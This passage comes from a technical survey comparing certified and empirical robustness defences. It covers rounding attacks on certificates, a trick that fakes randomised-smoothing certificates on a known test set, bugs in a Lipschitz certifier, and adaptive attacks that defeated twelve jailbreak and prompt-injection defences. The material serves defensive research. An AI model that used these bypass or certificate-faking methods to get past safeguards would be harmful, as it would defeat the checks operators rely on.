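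Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, searched for such cases systematically. Their attack moves an image towards the decision boundary, stops at the edge of the computed radius and tries many nearby stored values. They tested it on 45 linear classifiers, each trained to tell two handwritten digits apart. The certified radius of a linear classifier has an exact formula, so no attack should succeed within it, but theirs succeeded on up to 23.24% of a classifier's test images.

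Most of those successes may occur because the program that computes the size of the change also rounds, so a change can be slightly larger than it appears. When Jin and colleagues counted only changes whose exact size was certain to be within the reported radius, the highest success rate was 0.16%, and 34 of the 45 classifiers had no successes.

They also attacked small neural networks, none of them transformers, using only the looser way of measuring. For one ordinary network with 100 hidden units, they found adversarial examples for 9,671 images, then ran a verifier at exactly those distances. It wrongly certified the network as robust for 1,531 of the images, or 15.83%. Against randomised smoothing, the attack succeeded on up to 21.11% of images, although the stated chance of error was 0.1%.

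In one example from Jin and colleagues, the error is in the thirteenth decimal place. This makes little practical difference, because an attacker could get the same result with a change just outside the radius. But rounding errors can accumulate. In a linear classifier with extremely large inputs, the computed radius was off by as much as 1,000, so subtracting a small safety margin isn't a general solution. They propose interval arithmetic instead. The program tracks a lower and an upper limit for every intermediate result, rounds them outwards, and reports the lower limit of the radius. In their tests on random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate from about 50% to zero.

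### Noise that reveals the original image

Randomised smoothing has a worse problem, which Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, demonstrated with a one-line classifier. For a fixed number $a$, it returns 1 if

$$(x - a) + a = x$$

and 0 otherwise. With real numbers the answer is always 1, but rounding can make it 0.

Suppose again that a computer keeps three significant digits, and let $a = 0.824$. Adding noise of 0.00123 to $a$ gives 0.82523, which the computer stores as 0.825. Subtracting $a$ leaves 0.001, and adding $a$ back gives 0.825 again, so the classifier returns 1. Adding the same noise to zero gives 0.00123. Subtracting $a$ gives −0.82277, stored as −0.823, and adding $a$ back gives 0.001. The last two digits of 0.00123 are lost, so the classifier returns 0.

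The low-order digits therefore reveal which number the noise was added to. The smoothing theorem relies on noisy copies of two nearby inputs being hard to tell apart, but here a classifier can often distinguish them. With ordinary computer precision and noise of standard deviation 0.5, the smoothed classifier had a certified radius of 1.26 around $a = 210/255$, but it gave a different label to zero, which is 0.82 away.

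Voráček and Hein extended the trick to images. They built a classifier that separates the CIFAR-10 categories into two groups and has a certified accuracy of 100% on 1,000 test images at a radius of 3, but each of those images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could use the same trick to fake certificates on a test set it already knows, while its product classifies all other images normally.

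The repair restricts noisy pixels to the same steps of 1/255 that an image file uses, extended below black and above white. Instead of adding noise to a stored pixel value, it calculates the probability that Gaussian noise would lead to each step, in arithmetic precise enough to bound the error, and then picks steps at random with those probabilities. The noisy pixels therefore have no low-order digits that could reveal the original image.

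With 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image, the sound version took 9.87 seconds per image when it reused the same noise for every image, compared with 9.82 seconds for the standard version. Drawing fresh noise for each image raised the time to 31.70 seconds. Certified accuracy hardly changed. With noise of 0.25, it was 60.0% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 60.2% for the standard version. Published smoothing results for ordinary classifiers are therefore probably close to correct, even though the programs that produced them don't strictly prove them. The repair changes only the noise, so it works for transformers as well as for the convolutional networks in the experiments.

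### A false 98.42% and a certifier with a checked proof

Ordinary programming mistakes can do more damage than rounding. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examined a 2021 certifier by Leino and colleagues, which divides a classifier's margin by its Lipschitz constant. If the program underestimates the constant, the certified radius is too large.

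The certifier estimated the constant of each layer's matrix $M$ by power iteration. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by $M^T M$ and measures how much $M$ stretches the result. The estimate approaches the true constant from below, so it is never guaranteed to be high enough. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. Starting with $M_0 = M$, it computes

$$M_{i+1} = M_i^T M_i, \qquad \|M\| \le \|M_n\|_F^{1/2^n},$$

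where $\|M\|$ is the most that $M$ can stretch a vector and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Take a matrix that doubles one number and leaves another unchanged, so that its constant is 2. Starting power iteration from the vector (1, 1) gives these estimates:

| Iterations | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

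Either method would be accurate enough here after a few iterations, but only the right-hand column can support a proof.

The 2021 program also had a bug. To avoid dividing by zero, it added $10^{-9}$ to each vector's length before rescaling the vector. In a layer with tiny weights, the added amount can exceed the length, and the estimate then shrinks with every iteration. To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. The two changes cancel out, so the classifier was no more robust than before, but the program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius fooled the classifier on 8,682 of the images the program certified.

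A separate mistake made the program certify an input at every radius if the model's output scores for it were all equal. Such an input is on the decision boundary, where the largest valid radius is zero. An attacker with the model's weights can search for such inputs.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, and used exact fractions to avoid rounding. On an MNIST classifier trained for robustness, the new program certified 95.74% of images at a radius of 0.3, only 0.02 percentage points fewer than the old one. The bugs had therefore made little difference for this honestly trained model, but they matter if someone supplies a model or an input designed to exploit them.

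The new certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, which excludes every transformer. Its best CIFAR-10 classifier had a certified accuracy of 35.95% at a radius of 36/255, compared with 78.1% for LiResNet, which uses an unverified certifier. The proof also assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic, but real networks round at every layer. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this remaining gap.

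### Model calls and lost accuracy

A correct certificate may still require too much computation to be practical. The table compares the number of model runs per input and the effect on ordinary inputs. Certifying an answer may take far more runs than producing it.

| Method | Runs to answer | Runs to certify | Effect on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoothing | 100 or more | 10,000 to 100,000 | CIFAR-10 accuracy of 87.8% with noise of 0.12 and 51.2% with noise of 1 |
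| Strips against patches | 224, each on part of the image | The same 224 | ImageNet accuracy of 69.3% for ViT-B with narrow strips |
| Erase-and-check, suffixes of up to 20 tokens | 21 by the filter, then one reply | No extra runs | About 2% to 3% of harmless prompts rejected |
| SmoothLLM (conditional certificate) | Up to 20 replies | No extra runs | Accuracy on a common-sense test down from 76.7% to 70.3% |
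| Lipschitz network | 1 | The same 1 | ImageNet accuracy of 57.0% for the largest LipNeXt |
| Bound propagation, six-layer text classifier | 1 | 1, plus 11 seconds to 16 minutes of computing bounds | None, because the network is unchanged |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from Voráček and Hein's tests of one type of convolutional network. On ImageNet, at the speeds Cohen and colleagues measured, classifying a million photographs a day with 100 noisy copies each would take about two GPUs, while certifying them all would take nearly 1,300. An operator could measure certified accuracy once on a test set and then use the faster procedure, but would not know which individual answers had certificates.

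Lipschitz networks avoid this choice and need only a single run for a guarantee, which is the least computation currently known, according to Brau and colleagues. However, some of the work happens in advance. Tobler and colleagues' certifier took 19 hours on a laptop to bound the Lipschitz constant of its CIFAR-10 network, then about 8 milliseconds for each certificate. The larger drawback is lower accuracy. LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 82.8% for smoothing with a diffusion denoiser and a pretrained transformer.

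There is little evidence that any commercial product uses certified defences despite these drawbacks. Pratap and colleagues ran SmoothLLM and erase-and-check on a single workstation, which shows that an operator can install them but not that any service does. Google's Model Armor, the commercial filter in the next comparison, is an empirical defence. Voráček and Hein expected regulation to create demand for certificates, citing the draft European AI Act's robustness requirements for safety-critical systems.

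### Guarantees against attacks not yet invented

The best argument for certificates is that a sound one covers every change in its perturbation set, including changes that no current attack can find. For example, the 2023 guarantee for erase-and-check also covers 20-token suffixes from the algorithms that AI agents wrote in 2026.

Empirical defences have no such protection, and their published results can be badly misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, using attackers who adapted to each defence. The originally published attack success rates for most of them were close to zero.

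| Type of defence | Name | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI | Over 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Over 90% |
| | Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
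| Hidden test of the input | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

All 12 defences failed to some degree, and attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against nine of them. The success rate against Meta SecAlign was 96%, compared with a previously reported 2% on a fixed set of attacks. The rates aren't comparable across defences because each defence kept the benchmark from its own paper. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand. Participants in a competition of more than 500 people also defeated every defence they were given. On a subset of those tests, participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time.

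Nasr and colleagues describe adversarial training on images as a partial exception to this pattern. They note that it has held up when the training searches for new attacks at every step, but only against the kinds of change used in training.

The study doesn't show that certified defences would have done better, because none of the 12 was certified. Several of the successful attacks it prints are paragraphs of readable prose, much longer than a 20-token suffix. Erase-and-check with that limit would have given no guarantee against them, and the fluent prompts in the August 2026 audit suggest it might not have stopped them either. The advantage of a certificate is that the operator knows its limit in advance, in this case 20 added tokens, whereas the operator of an empirical defence learns the limit when an attack gets through.

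### When an unproved defence may protect more

Someone who only wants a model to classify as many inputs as possible correctly under attack may still prefer an empirical defence. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained ViT-L/2 kept 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack when every pixel value could change by up to 8/255. A smoothing certificate would need an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74 to cover all those changes. The network that Voráček and Hein tested had a certified accuracy of 18.2% at a radius of 1.5 and 11.2% at 2.0.

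That comparison favours the transformer, which is newer and had far more training data. The $\ell_2$ ball also contains many changes that the pixel limit rules out. Even so, if a new attack cut the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 40%, the transformer would still classify more than twice as many attacked images correctly as the smoothed network could guarantee. An operator would have to judge how likely a much stronger attack is. AutoAttack has been a standard test since 2020, and the best image defences have not collapsed as the language-model defences did.

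The gap between measured and certified robustness can also be small. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the attacks that Tobler and colleagues tried failed to change the label of about 97.5% of images, and their certifier proved that 95.74% were robust. However, MNIST is an easy task, and the network was trained for certification.

The case for empirical defences is more modest for language models. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of a system because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Such attacks may be most of what a service usually faces, even if a patient attacker can get past the detectors.

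Operators can combine certified defences with adversarial or safety training. The CIFAR-10 networks in Voráček and Hein's smoothing tests were adversarially trained, which makes a base classifier's votes more consistent and enlarges its certificates. A chatbot could likewise run erase-and-check in front of a model with strong safety training. The filter would guarantee protection against short additions to harmful requests it recognises, but the model's own refusals would be the only defence against a harmful request disguised as a convincing story.
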